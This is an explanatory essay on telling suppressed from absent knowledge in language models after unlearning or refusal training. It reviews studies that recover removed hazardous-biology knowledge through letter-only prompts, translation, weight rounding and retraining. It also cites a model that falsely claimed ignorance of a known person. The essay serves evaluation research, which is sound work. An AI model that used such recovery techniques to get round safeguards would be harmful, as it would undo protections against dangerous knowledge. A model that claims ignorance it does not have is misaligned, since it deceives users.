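Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so they occasionally pick a very unlikely one. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes brief bursts of gibberish in that model's reasoning, such as a random Tibetan token in an otherwise coherent passage. Such tokens had little effect on the text that followed. The report attributes the bursts to the large number of very unlikely tokens, which makes it likely that one will occasionally be picked. They were more common where the model was already less certain of its next token. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also be less certain when answering questions about it, so random sampling alone could produce more gibberish on that subject than on others.

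The evaluator can check for this by repeating the questions with random sampling turned off, so that the model always takes its most likely token. Rare tokens picked by chance should then disappear, but RMU's nonsense may well remain, since it comes from the scores the model gives to tokens. This setting can also make a weak model repeat itself endlessly, so nonsense is stronger evidence of suppression if it appears both with and without random sampling.

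A small model may also struggle with any technical question, long prompts, or an unfamiliar chat format. If so, it will usually answer equally difficult questions on other subjects badly too. If an outside company hosts the model, a faulty installation may be corrupting the output, so the evaluator should repeat the test with another host where possible.

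## Refusals and claims of not knowing

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, asked two altered versions of Llama 3.1 what position the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach held at Berlin. One replied that he was Chancellor of Germany, and the other that it couldn't find any information on a person of that name. The original model had correctly answered 74% of multiple-choice questions about Wattenbach and nine other people. A model that never learned about Wattenbach could have given either reply, and a model with strict privacy training might have declined to discuss him.

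Refusals and claims of not knowing are harder to interpret than broken text. A model can say "I won't say" or "I don't know", or give a confident wrong answer, whether its knowledge is suppressed or absent, so an evaluator can learn little from the wording alone. The evaluator can learn more by making the model answer the questions it declined and counting how many it gets right.

### Where each reply comes from

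"I won't say" usually comes from refusal training, but it can also come from outside the model. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that leave the weights unchanged and use a prompt or a separate detector to catch sensitive questions. When a service uses a detector, an evaluator is testing both the detector and the model.

The answer "I don't know" can have several sources. Some developers train models to decline when they are unsure. Unlearning researchers also train models to give stock phrases of ignorance, often taken from a list that came with the TOFU benchmark. The simplest method replaces every answer in the forget set with "I don't know" and trains the model on the result. Another shows the model pairs of replies and trains it to prefer the stock phrase to the true answer. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) draws the preferred reply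 at random from a pool of 100 phrases, translated for each language, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat a single phrase. An evaluator therefore can't rely on repeated wording to detect this training.

Researchers disagree about whether this is unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) classes both methods as safety training, while *Unlearners Can Lie* treats training on such phrases as one of three main families of unlearning. The training only specifies what the model should reply and doesn't require the knowledge to be removed. *Unlearners Can Lie* tested one method of this kind and found that the model declined many questions about hazardous biology but still scored well on the WMDP biology test.

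An instruction alone can have the same effect. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a model told to act as if it had never heard of Stephen King. In its reasoning, the model identified King as the author of *The Shining* and noted that it was not allowed to mention him, but it replied that it had no information about him. Evaluators should read the model's reasoning where a service shows it.

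Unlearning methods that teach a model substitute answers, such as the one Eldan and Russinovich used for their Harry Potter model, produce confident wrong answers, and RMU sometimes does too. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, an RMU model asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, made up a description of the drug. Models that simply lack a fact often invent an answer too.

The two kinds of refusal also look similar inside a model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that "I don't know" and "I won't say" shift the hidden state in largely the same direction (cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the best-matching layer) and differ mainly in the last layers.

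### Asking the refused questions again as multiple choice

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, asked the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 all 3,668 WMDP questions in two forms. For the open form, they removed the answer options and reworded questions that depended on them. They collected ten responses to each open question from Llama and eight from Qwen, sampled with some randomness, and identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". For the multiple-choice form, they gave the models the options and told them to reply with only a letter.

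Llama refused in 3,713 of its 36,680 open replies (10%), and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (1.3%). The models almost never refused the same questions in multiple-choice form, even those Llama had refused in more than half of its open replies. Both models were about as accurate on questions they had refused as on questions they had never refused, and Epifantsev and colleagues found no significant correlation between refusals and correct answers. In several subject areas, accuracy on the questions a model usually refused was as high as on the others, or higher.

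Qwen's refusals were concentrated in 67 questions, which it declined in an average of five or six of eight attempts. When given these questions as multiple choice, it answered 40 correctly (60%, with a standard error of about 6 points). That is far above chance, and more than three standard errors above the roughly 40% that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored on WMDP biology. The comparison with the filtered models is rough, because the 67 questions may also include chemistry and cybersecurity, for which no such baseline exists.

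The central test of whether a model is withholding knowledge is its accuracy on the questions it refuses. A model that refuses because it lacks the facts should do no better on those questions than a model that never learned them, while one that refuses because of the topic should do about as well as it does on questions it answers freely. How often a model refuses, or how it words the refusal, doesn't separate the two cases in this way.

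The test needs about 100 refused questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered and weakly filtered models (53% against 41%). This assumes a 5% significance level and that the lower score is already known.

The instruction to reply with only a letter matters more than the options. Epifantsev and colleagues tested questions that Llama usually refused in open form but got right as multiple choice. When they showed the options and told the model that the question was multiple choice, the probability of a reply that began like a refusal was still between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding the letter-only instruction cut this to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. An evaluator who leaves out the instruction may record refusals as wrong answers and conclude that the model lacks the knowledge.

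They then switched off the ten attention heads (separate units of the model's attention mechanism) that contributed most to Llama's answer letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.64, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, although the same intervention did not bring refusals back in Qwen. Removing the hidden-state direction associated with refusal hardly changed Llama's probability of choosing the correct letter, so its ability to answer seems largely separate from its tendency to refuse.

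An evaluator who can read token probabilities may not need repeated samples to measure refusal, because 99.5% of Llama's refusals began with the word "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies. However, searching for refusal phrases can confuse refusals with claims of not knowing. "I cannot help with that" and "I cannot find any record of that" both contain "I cannot", but only the second claims ignorance, so an evaluator comparing the two has to sort replies by meaning.

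Offering "I don't know" as a fifth option is not a good substitute for this test. *Unlearners Can Lie* replaced the text of that option with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. A model that picks the option for its meaning should stop picking it after the change. When the paper moved the special option to random positions, models treated with gradient-ascent methods, which it takes to include NPO, chose it about as often as expected by chance, so their earlier preference had been for a position in the list. This preference may partly explain why the NPO model described earlier so often chose an apology over the four biology answers.

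A low score on the refused questions doesn't prove ignorance, because a developer can combine two kinds of training. *Unlearners Can Lie* proposes training an RMU model to say that it doesn't know. Since RMU also lowers multiple-choice scores, a model trained in both ways could decline the open questions and then fail them as multiple choice. An honest model that never learned the biology would produce the same results.

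### Whether refusals follow difficulty

A model that says "I don't know" honestly should say it most often on questions it would get wrong. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, measure this with the Refusal Index, defined as

$$\text{RI}=\text{corr}\bigl(\text{rank}(r_i),\,\text{rank}(w_i)\bigr)$$

where *r*ᵢ is the probability that the model refuses question *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the probability that it gets the question wrong when it has to answer. An index of 1 means that the model is always more likely to refuse a harder question than an easier one. An index of 0 means that refusals and difficulty are unrelated.

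Neither probability can be measured from a single reply, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two rounds of questions. The model may decline questions in the first round but has to answer them in the second. This sorts the questions into four groups, by whether the model first refused or answered and whether its answer was right or wrong. The researchers treat the tendency to refuse and the tendency to err as normally distributed, find the correlation ρ between them that best fits the four counts, and convert ρ into a rank correlation.

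In a hypothetical example, two models are asked the same 100 questions, 50 on virology and 50 on geology. Each refuses 50 questions and would get 50 of the 100 right if it had to answer them all. One mostly refuses hard questions in either subject, while the other refuses every virology question and no geology questions.

| Refusals follow | Refused, right when made to answer | Refused, wrong when made to answer | Answered, right | Answered, wrong | Refusal Index |
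|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 16 | 34 | 34 | 16 | 0.52 |
| Topic | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

When half the questions are refused and half are wrong, the calculation is short. If *p* is the share of all questions that are both refused and wrong,

$$\rho=\sin\bigl(2\pi(p-\tfrac14)\bigr),\qquad \text{RI}=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$$

For the first model, *p* is 0.34, which gives a ρ of 0.54 and an index of 0.52. For the second, *p* is 0.25, and ρ and the index are both 0. The second model has as much knowledge of virology as of geology, so it is withholding its knowledge of virology.

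Pan and colleagues calculated the index for 16 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and got values from 0.12 to 0.52. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the newest systems. The table shows six of the 16 models, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two shares.

| Model | Refused | Right | Wrong | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
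| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 2% | 5% | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 9% | 6% | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 74% | 5% | 21% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 16% | 34% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 34% | 60% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 8% | 51% | 0.12 |

One of the 16 results is unusable because the value for Gemma 3 lies outside its confidence interval. The intervals for the other 15 are all above zero, so these models refuse hard questions more often than easy ones. But even the best decline many questions they would have got right. In the invented example, the model whose refusals follow difficulty has an index as high as any of the 16, yet it still gets 16 of its 50 refused questions right. A few correct answers among the refused questions therefore don't prove that a model is deliberately withholding knowledge. An evaluator should compare them with the same model's correct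 answers to ordinary questions it declined.

The index does have a practical advantage over a simple refusal rate, because it changes less with the prompt. When Pan and colleagues used four prompts to make five models more or less willing to decline, the refusal rates varied by an average of 39% of their mean, and the index by only 9%. The prompts mostly changed how many questions a model refused and had little effect on which ones it was most inclined to refuse.

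However, the index can detect withheld knowledge only in combination with high accuracy on the refused questions. A model that refused questions at random would also score 0. If the second model in the example had never learned virology, but guessed 18 of the 50 virology answers correctly and knew 32 of the 50 in geology, the same refusals would give an index of 0.41, although they would still follow the topic exactly. Pan and colleagues also warn that the index may not carry over to safety refusals.

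In the second round, open questions are better than multiple choice if the model will answer them. A model that doesn't know an obscure date will rarely guess it, so a correct open answer is strong evidence of knowledge. Models trained to refuse on safety grounds may keep refusing open questions, and multiple choice is then the practical alternative.

### What successful removal should look like

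Sun and colleagues argue that a model which has lost a fact should decline to answer. They define unlearning as making the model as uncertain about the fact as a model trained on the same data without it. They use "obfuscation" for only adding wrong or distracting information, which leaves the original fact in the model.

Their own method, DF-MCQ, generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person and trains the model to give every option the same probability. The training doesn't require the correct answers. A second loss keeps the original probabilities on questions about other people. They compared it with NPO and a refinement of Eldan and Russinovich's method, which trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name inserted. This refinement produced the claim that Wattenbach was Chancellor of Germany.

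After DF-MCQ, Llama 3.1 declined 92.7% of open questions about the people it was meant to forget. It declined 9.2% after the name-swapping method and none after NPO. On questions with five options, where guessing gives 20%, the model scored 18.9% after DF-MCQ and 36.7% after name-swapping. For one pair of people, name-swapping raised the number of correct choices from 19 to 28 out of 39. A model can therefore give confident wrong answers to open questions and still pick the right answer from a list.

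These results are good evidence that wrong answers can hide knowledge, but weaker evidence that refusal shows the knowledge is absent. Sun and colleagues adjusted the strength of training until the model replied that it had no information, so the high refusal rate is partly due to their choice of settings. They did not test whether retraining brings the facts back. When they required the DF-MCQ model to answer yes or no, it said yes to 78% of true statements about the people and to between 58% and 75% of false ones, depending on the set. There were only 23 true statements, so the difference could be due to chance, or the model could still have some of the knowledge.

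*Unlearners Can Lie* argues for a similar standard on different grounds: an honest model should acknowledge what it no longer knows and keep to that answer when the user asks again. The paper therefore measures how often a model that refuses at first also refuses the second time. This is a sensible rule for how a product should treat its users, since an invented account of a withdrawn drug could hurt someone. But the measure doesn't distinguish a model that drops its refusal and invents an answer from one that drops it and gives the right answer. An evaluator looking for suppressed knowledge should also grade the second reply for correctness.

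Yang and colleagues combine removal with refusal. They argue that removal alone makes the model produce gibberish or invent answers, while a model that only refuses still holds the knowledge where an attacker can reach it. They train the model to give generally low raw scores for the next token on questions about the forgotten subject, then have it decline whenever a measure based on those scores crosses a threshold. They aim to make the model safer and easier to use, which again differs from making it resemble a model that never learned the subject.

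Sun and colleagues start from the right standard for telling suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge, which is a comparison with a model trained without the fact. However, they trained no such model, and two of their criteria don't follow from this definition. They assume that a model lacking an answer will decline to give one, provided that it isn't prone to inventing answers, but many models are. GPT-4.1 declined only 6% of the SimpleQA questions and got 60% wrong. If its developers had filtered a subject out of its training data, it would more likely have invented answers on that subject than declined. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declined 93% of the questions, would more likely have declined.

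Equal probabilities are the other doubtful criterion. In all five groups of people that Sun and colleagues tested, the DF-MCQ model's uncertainty over the options was at its maximum, to two decimal places. A model that never learned about someone would, like the filtered biology models, still give some options higher probabilities than others, because a name can suggest a nationality and some wrong options are implausible. An evaluator with access to the probabilities should therefore treat perfectly even ones over hundreds of questions as a sign of training.

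Models differ in how they respond when they don't know something, so the evaluator should first ask the model under test questions it can't know the answer to, such as questions about invented people or places. If the model usually makes up a biography for a person who doesn't exist, but says "I don't know" to nearly every question about one real subject, someone has probably trained it to answer that way about that subject. If it says "I don't know" in both cases, that is how it normally responds when it doesn't know, and the reply is no reason to suspect suppression.

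### Filtered models that refuse

Even when a model has been trained to refuse questions on a particular subject, its refusal doesn't show that it knows the answers. A developer who filters virology out of the training data may also train the model to refuse virology questions, either as a second safeguard or because the company applies the same refusal training to every model. The model would then reply "I can't help with that" to questions it couldn't answer anyway.

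Rathi and Radford found that models trained with medical words and phrases filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Researchers had reason to doubt that filtered models would learn this well, since a model may need to know something about a dangerous subject to recognise it. In two earlier studies that Rathi and Radford cite, models that had seen less undesirable content in pretraining were harder to train to refuse properly. But to refuse a medical question, a model only has to recognise that it is about medicine, which takes much less knowledge than answering it.

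If a developer trains all its models to refuse virology questions, models with and without the knowledge will refuse about equally often, so the likelihood ratio for a refusal is close to 1. Asking about a made-up virus can help an evaluator identify this situation. If the model refuses these questions as often as questions about real viruses, and in the same words, its refusals depend on the topic and not on whether it has an answer to withhold. The evaluator then has to rely on the answers the model gives when it can't refuse, and compare them with a reference model's.

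## Different answers to the same fact in different question formats

Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. An evaluator can ask a model for this fact in several ways, each requiring the model to do something different.

| Format | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Where was Wattenbach born: Vienna, Rantzau or Berlin? | Recognise the answer among visible options |
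| Yes or no | Was Wattenbach born in Rantzau? | Recognise a true statement |
| Cloze | "Wattenbach was born in", scored with each town in turn | Find the right town more probable than the others |
| Free answer | Where was Wattenbach born? | Recall the town |
| Paraphrase | What is Wattenbach's birthplace? | Recall the town from different words |
| Reversed | Which historian was born in Rantzau? | Recall the person from the town |
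| Two-step | In which German state was Wattenbach born? | Recall the town, then infer the state |

A model that picks Rantzau from a list but cannot name it unaided may have had the fact suppressed. But unaltered models also recognise more facts than they can recall, and they often change their answers when the wording changes. A mismatch between formats therefore suggests suppression only if it is larger than the same model's mismatch on other facts, or is in an unusual direction.

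### How much the wording matters to ordinary models

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded the questions in four factual and mathematical benchmarks without changing their meaning, and put them to 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but the share of questions that a model got right in one wording and wrong in another reached more than 23%. Accuracy can stay steady because gains and losses offset each other. If 12 questions in 100 go from right to wrong and 11 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by one point. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, on average, models gave two or more different answers to between 15% and 30% of questions across paraphrases, so it would not be unusual for a model to change its answer to a fifth of virology questions.

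Ignorance also causes inconsistency. A model that guesses at random among four options each time will get 37.5% of questions right in one of two wordings and wrong in the other, well above the rates for models that know much of the material. With five wordings, it will get 76% of the questions right at least once. An evaluator who counts a fact as known if the model chooses it in any wording would conclude that this model knows most of the subject.

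When a model answers freely, by contrast, a right answer in even one wording is evidence that it holds the fact, because it can rarely guess something like an obscure birthplace. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses a similar argument when it treats a right answer to the original question and a wrong one to a paraphrase as a sign of unstable knowledge. The argument works for answers that are hard to guess. It also applies to unlearned models, which often still give a high probability to an answer they were trained to forget when the unlearning did not cover the question's wording.

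Stable answers do not show that a model read the material in training, either. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) tested models on sentences about cause and effect, some from their training data and some newer. The models' predictions were no more consistent across paraphrases for the sentences they had seen than for the newer ones. That task requires interpreting a sentence, so the result may not carry over to recalling a fact such as a birthplace.

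### Recognising a fact and recalling it

O'Brien and colleagues also tested six other open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the two reduced sets of WMDP biology questions. The models scored between 52% and 65% on the robust multiple-choice questions and between 36% and 50% on the cloze questions. Each did 11 to 18 points better on multiple choice. The two sets overlap but differ, since the cloze set leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without their options. Removing easily guessed questions from the multiple-choice set should, if anything, have made the difference in scores smaller.

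*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between a model storing a fact and being able to recall it when it has to produce the answer itself. Models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but they recalled far fewer of the rare facts they had stored. So an unaltered model can fail an open-ended question about an obscure virus and still have the answer stored. This is a serious problem for any test of suppression, because hazardous facts are mostly obscure. The paper measured recall without letting the models reason first, and an evaluator should keep the reasoning setting the same in every format.

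Models can also fail a question simply because it is reversed, which is known as the reversal curse. A model that can say where Wattenbach was born may fail to name him when asked which historian was born in Rantzau. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that models handled reversed questions well as multiple choice but struggled when they had to generate the answer. It is therefore normal for a model to fail a reversed question in free form but answer it correctly when given options.

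### Circuit-broken and filtered models

Nearly every model does better on multiple choice than on cloze questions, so a gap alone is weak evidence of whether knowledge is suppressed or absent, though its size and direction may be more informative. O'Brien and colleagues trained models that allow a direct comparison, because some never learned the biology and others learned it before circuit breaking suppressed it. The scores below come from the group's own model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*.

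| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 6.6 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% | 0.4 |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 10.9 |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 7.2 |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking | 25.00% | 26.12% | −1.1 |
| Weak filter, circuit breaking | 25.46% | 26.77% | −1.3 |

The circuit-broken model scored 4.5 to 6 points lower than the filtered models on multiple choice and 2 to 5 points higher on cloze questions. The filtered models' pattern is what we would expect from models that don't know the subject, because clues in the answer options help only on multiple choice. So a model that does as well on cloze questions as on multiple choice doesn't look like one that never learned the subject.

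Circuit breaking may cause this pattern by making it harder for the model to read the options. It redirects the hidden state on text about biology, and a multiple-choice prompt, with its question and four statements, contains much more of that text than a cloze prompt does. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but the last two rows of the table support it. Circuit breaking lowered the strongly filtered model's multiple-choice score by about 10 points and barely changed its cloze score. That model had very little hazardous knowledge to suppress, so most of what it lost must have been skill at guessing and general biology. Its MMLU score also fell from 43.2% to 39.5%, so some of the damage went beyond biology.

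The same two rows show that the gap almost disappears after circuit breaking whether or not the model ever learned the facts. Its near disappearance is therefore evidence that someone altered the model, but only the cloze score could show that knowledge remains. After circuit breaking, the unfiltered model scored 29.1% on cloze questions, and the filtered models scored 26.1% and 26.8%. The sampling error on each difference is about 1.9 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

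Even the cloze advantage depends on the exact method. O'Brien and colleagues also combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's hidden states to bring out the unwanted answers while training it not to give them. The unfiltered model then scored 27.42% on multiple choice and 24.44% on cloze questions. The strongly filtered model had the same cloze score, so an evaluator looking for a raised cloze score would have missed the suppression.

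Other treatments change the gap in the opposite direction. After Sun and colleagues applied a name-swapping method to Llama 3.1, the model gave wrong free answers about people such as Wattenbach but still chose the right multiple-choice option well above chance. Refusal training can have a similar effect, because a model may decline an open question but answer it when given lettered options. Suppression can thus make multiple-choice scores either unusually low or unusually high compared with scores in other formats. The Deep Ignorance results cover one subject and one model design with no chat training, and they don't show how RMU or NPO would change the gap.

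### Questions that take two steps

An unlearning method may suppress the direct answer to a question but leave the fact available for reasoning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a model that can no longer give Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is on. The paper's benchmark tests for this with six kinds of multi-step question.

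They took single facts from two existing collections, one drawn from Wikidata and the other from the Harry Potter novels, and combined them. For instance, Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and France is in Europe. GPT-4o then wrote a question asking on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. A second model split each question back into its steps, and a third checked that it had only one answer. Qian and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and to two Qwen3 models (14 and 32 billion). They measured forgetting as

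$$\text{forget quality}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

so 100% means that the model lost every answer it used to get right, and a negative value means that it improved. The results for Llama 3.1 varied widely by type of question.

| Type of question | What it asks | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | The fact itself | 71.9% | 22.0% |
| Chain | The continent of a person's country | 60.6% | 33.0% |
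| Rule and case | What Harry Potter does as a Quidditch Seeker | 63.0% | 6.8% |
| Alias | A fact about someone under another name | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| Shared property | What two of the owls have in common | 44.3% | 87.9% |
| Elimination | Which candidate is left once the others are ruled out | 31.4% | 81.3% |
| Rule in reverse | What follows if a rule's consequence fails to hold | 26.8% | 10.6% |

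After NPO, the model had lost 72% of its accuracy on direct questions but only 27% to 31% on the last two types. Those two types need the least knowledge, so a model that never learned the facts could also do well on them. The smaller loss therefore doesn't show that the knowledge survived and that reasoning brought it out. An elimination question that names the candidates already contains the answer. One example of a rule in reverse states that all of Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic and that some unnamed person won't. Anyone can conclude that this person is not his student, without having read the books.

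Failing elimination questions may be more revealing than passing them. After RMU, Llama 3.1 lost 81% of its accuracy on elimination questions but only 22% on direct ones. Missing knowledge cannot explain why a model fails to pick the only candidate left. If it solves the same kind of puzzle about other subjects, something has probably interfered with its handling of this one. Like broken text, this would be evidence of tampering, but the model might still never have learned the facts.

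Qian and colleagues then tried to recover the lost answers. In one method, they asked each question five times with random sampling and counted the answer as recovered if any of the five replies was right. The table shows the share of lost answers recovered.

| Model | NPO, one-step | NPO, multi-step | RMU, one-step | RMU, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 49.2% | 59.1% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
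| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 29.8% | 31.7% | 32.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 39.0% | 47.0% | 33.7% | 42.1% |

Across the 18 combinations of six unlearning methods and three models, the multi-step rate was higher in 14, and the median difference was about 5 points. Qian and colleagues infer that unlearning blocks the direct route to a fact and leaves the deeper connections between facts intact. But multi-step questions can be easier to guess. A model that picked one of six continents at random would be right at least once in five tries 60% of the time. Picking from about 195 countries, it would be right at least once 2.5% of the time. The study didn't test a model that had never learned the facts, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from guessing. Its human reviewers checked whether each question broke down into the intended steps, which doesn't tell us whether someone could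 answer it without knowing the fact.

Another of their tests gives better evidence that the knowledge survived. They rounded each model's weights to 4-bit precision and asked each question once. In the NPO version of Llama 3.1, this brought back 82.3% of the lost one-step answers and 81.8% of the lost multi-step ones, so the multi-step questions had no advantage here. Rounding the weights cannot teach a model facts, and the model had only one attempt at each question, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. Running this test requires access to the model's weights.

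A model can sometimes guess the answer to a two-step question from clues in the question. Tom Cruise's name alone, for example, suggests an English-speaking country. An evaluator who can only send prompts should check for this by putting the same questions to a model that never learned the facts, or by asking them about invented people. Correct two-step answers are evidence that the model knows the fact only to the extent that it gives them more often than such clues would allow.

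### Comparing the formats

A fair comparison uses the same facts in every format and corrects each score for guessing. If *s* is the score and *g* is the score expected from random guessing, the corrected score is

$$k=\frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

For four options, *g* is 25%, and for a free answer it is close to zero. Yes-or-no questions need false statements as well as true ones. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the name-swapped model said yes to all 23 true statements about the people it was meant to forget, but also to all 522 false ones. The unaltered model also said yes to every true statement, but to only 30% of the false statements in one set and 48% in another. An evaluator should therefore subtract the rate of yes answers to false statements from the rate for true ones, which gives the name-swapped model a score of zero.

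Suppose an evaluator suspects that someone has suppressed a model's knowledge of the birthplaces of 200 historians. All numbers in this example are invented. The evaluator asks about the historians in three formats, then asks the same questions about 200 composers and 200 invented people. Nobody had reason to suppress the composers' birthplaces. The invented people's birthplaces are the control facts, and the evaluator writes their names and answer options in the same way as the real ones. The two-step question asks for the country of birth. The table gives the raw scores, with the corrected multiple-choice scores in brackets. The other formats need no correction because *g* is almost zero for them.

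| Format | Invented people | Composers | Historians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 31% (8%) | 73% (64%) | 52% (36%) |
| Free answer | 1% | 43% | 5% |
| Two-step | 40% | 70% | 46% |

The suspicious-looking gap in the historians' two-step score is almost as large for the invented people. The model names the right country for 46% of the historians and the right town for only 5%, a gap of 41 points. The gap for the invented people is 39 points, because many of their names indicate the country. The 2-point difference is well within sampling error.

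Multiple choice gives a clearer result. The corrected multiple-choice score is 31 points higher than the free-answer score for the historians and 7 points higher for the invented people. The difference of 24 points is about 3.6 standard errors, so the model recognises birthplaces that it does not state in free answers.

The historians' gap alone doesn't show that anyone suppressed the facts about them, because the composers have a gap too, of 21 points. A better test is the share of recognised facts that the model can also recall. For the composers, it scores 56 points above the invented people on multiple choice and 42 points above them on free answers, which is three-quarters as much. For the historians, it scores 28 points above the invented people on multiple choice, so the same ratio would give a free-answer score of about 22%. The actual score is 5%, about three standard errors lower.

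Suppression would explain the shortfall, but so would the historians appearing in far less text than the composers. The evaluator should choose composers who are about as little known as the historians, for example by matching the length of their encyclopedia articles. If the shortfall remains, absent knowledge is a poor explanation, because a model that had never learned the historians' birthplaces would have recognised no more of them than of the invented ones.

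## Sensitivity to keywords, surrounding text and language

A developer who wants a model to forget a fact has to train it on texts that state the fact in particular words, usually in one language. The model can reach a low forget loss just by learning to react to those words, and may still give the fact when a question is worded differently. Filtering the training data creates no such reaction, so if a model never learned virology, its performance on virology questions may vary a little with their wording or language, but no more than on other subjects it knows equally little about.

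If a model's answers on one topic are unusually sensitive to keywords, surrounding text or language, that is a reason to suspect suppression. The evidence is strongest when the evaluator changes only the vocabulary or sentence pattern, and weakest when the evaluator changes the language, because even models whose knowledge has not been suppressed can state a fact in one language and fail to state it in another.

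### What the training rewards

RMU is meant to change the model's hidden state on biology papers but not on Wikipedia text. Both contain many ordinary words such as "the" and "increase", so the model has to learn to tell them apart, and rare technical terms are an easy way to do that.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, compare the result of unlearning to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave whenever its input contains a trigger. An attacker plants a backdoor by training the model on examples that pair the trigger with a chosen output. In unlearning, the developer accidentally does something similar by pairing the vocabulary of the forget set with a random hidden state or with a low probability for the usual answer.

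Results for Eldan and Russinovich's unlearned Harry Potter model can depend heavily on the form of the test. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 check the model's continuations of short passages for names or details from the books that weren't in the prompt. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* that the unlearned model scored 0.09 on this measure, 77% below the original. When they asked both models trivia questions about the books, the gap was much smaller on questions with two options, and the unlearned model did better than the original on short-answer questions.

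Lynch and colleagues suspect that the training taught the model to avoid the books' vocabulary, which it doesn't need to answer "A" or "B". That doesn't explain the short-answer result, since many of those answers must be names from the books. The model may have learned to avoid the names mainly when it continues a story, because the training text was the novels.

### Rewording multiple-choice questions

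Doshi and Stickland tested rewording more broadly in 2024, on versions of Zephyr and Llama 3 treated with RMU or with LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent. They asked multiple-choice questions in 25 altered forms. Some put irrelevant text before the question or recast it as a poem or a conversation, others replaced the technical terms, and 11 were translations. They also tried 17 sets of solved examples. They reported the change that raised the score most for each of the twelve combinations of model, method and question set. It was a translation in five cases, solved examples in five and simpler vocabulary in one. In the remaining case, no change raised the score.

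The table shows the six cases where rewording or translation worked best. The share of questions answered is the overall score divided by the accuracy on answered questions.

| Model and method | Questions | Change | Overall score | Share answered | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, RMU | MMLU biology | Telugu | 9.7% → 29.8% | 25% → 96% | 38.6% → 31.2% |
| Zephyr, LLMU | WMDP biology | Bengali | 18.5% → 25.4% | 27% → 76% | 68.9% → 33.3% |
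| Zephyr, RMU | WMDP biology | Hindi | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 39.1% → 32.1% |
| Llama 3, LLMU | WMDP biology | Hindi | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 59.4% → 48.6% |
| Llama 3, LLMU | WMDP cybersecurity | Farsi | 1.0% → 17.8% | 2% → 38% | 51.4% → 46.8% |
| Llama 3, RMU | WMDP cybersecurity | Simpler terms | 6.0% → 16.4% | 18% → 60% | 33.6% → 27.4% |

The largest gain that Doshi and Stickland report, 1,750%, raises accuracy to only 17.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. In every row, the model answered many more questions but got a smaller share of those it answered right. Unanswered questions counted as wrong, so most of the improvement came from the model choosing a letter again. If each unanswered question is given the 25% credit expected from a guess, the best result, for Llama 3 in Hindi, rises to about 43%, close to what the never-learned models scored in English.

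Picking the best of 42 changes also inflates the result. A model that guessed at random on all 1,273 biology questions would, on average, score nearly 28% in the best of 42 independent attempts. Doshi and Stickland do not report how the original models did on the altered questions, or how any model did on other subjects altered in the same way, so the effect of the wording is unknown.

Yet the models still held the knowledge. After 1,000 steps of further training on general web text, the four models unlearned on WMDP scored between 65.7% and 72.7% on its biology questions, about the same as the original models' 66.3% and 71.0%. None of the 42 changes had come close to revealing this knowledge, so a model that still fails after rewording may have plenty of suppressed knowledge.

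### The opening words of an answer

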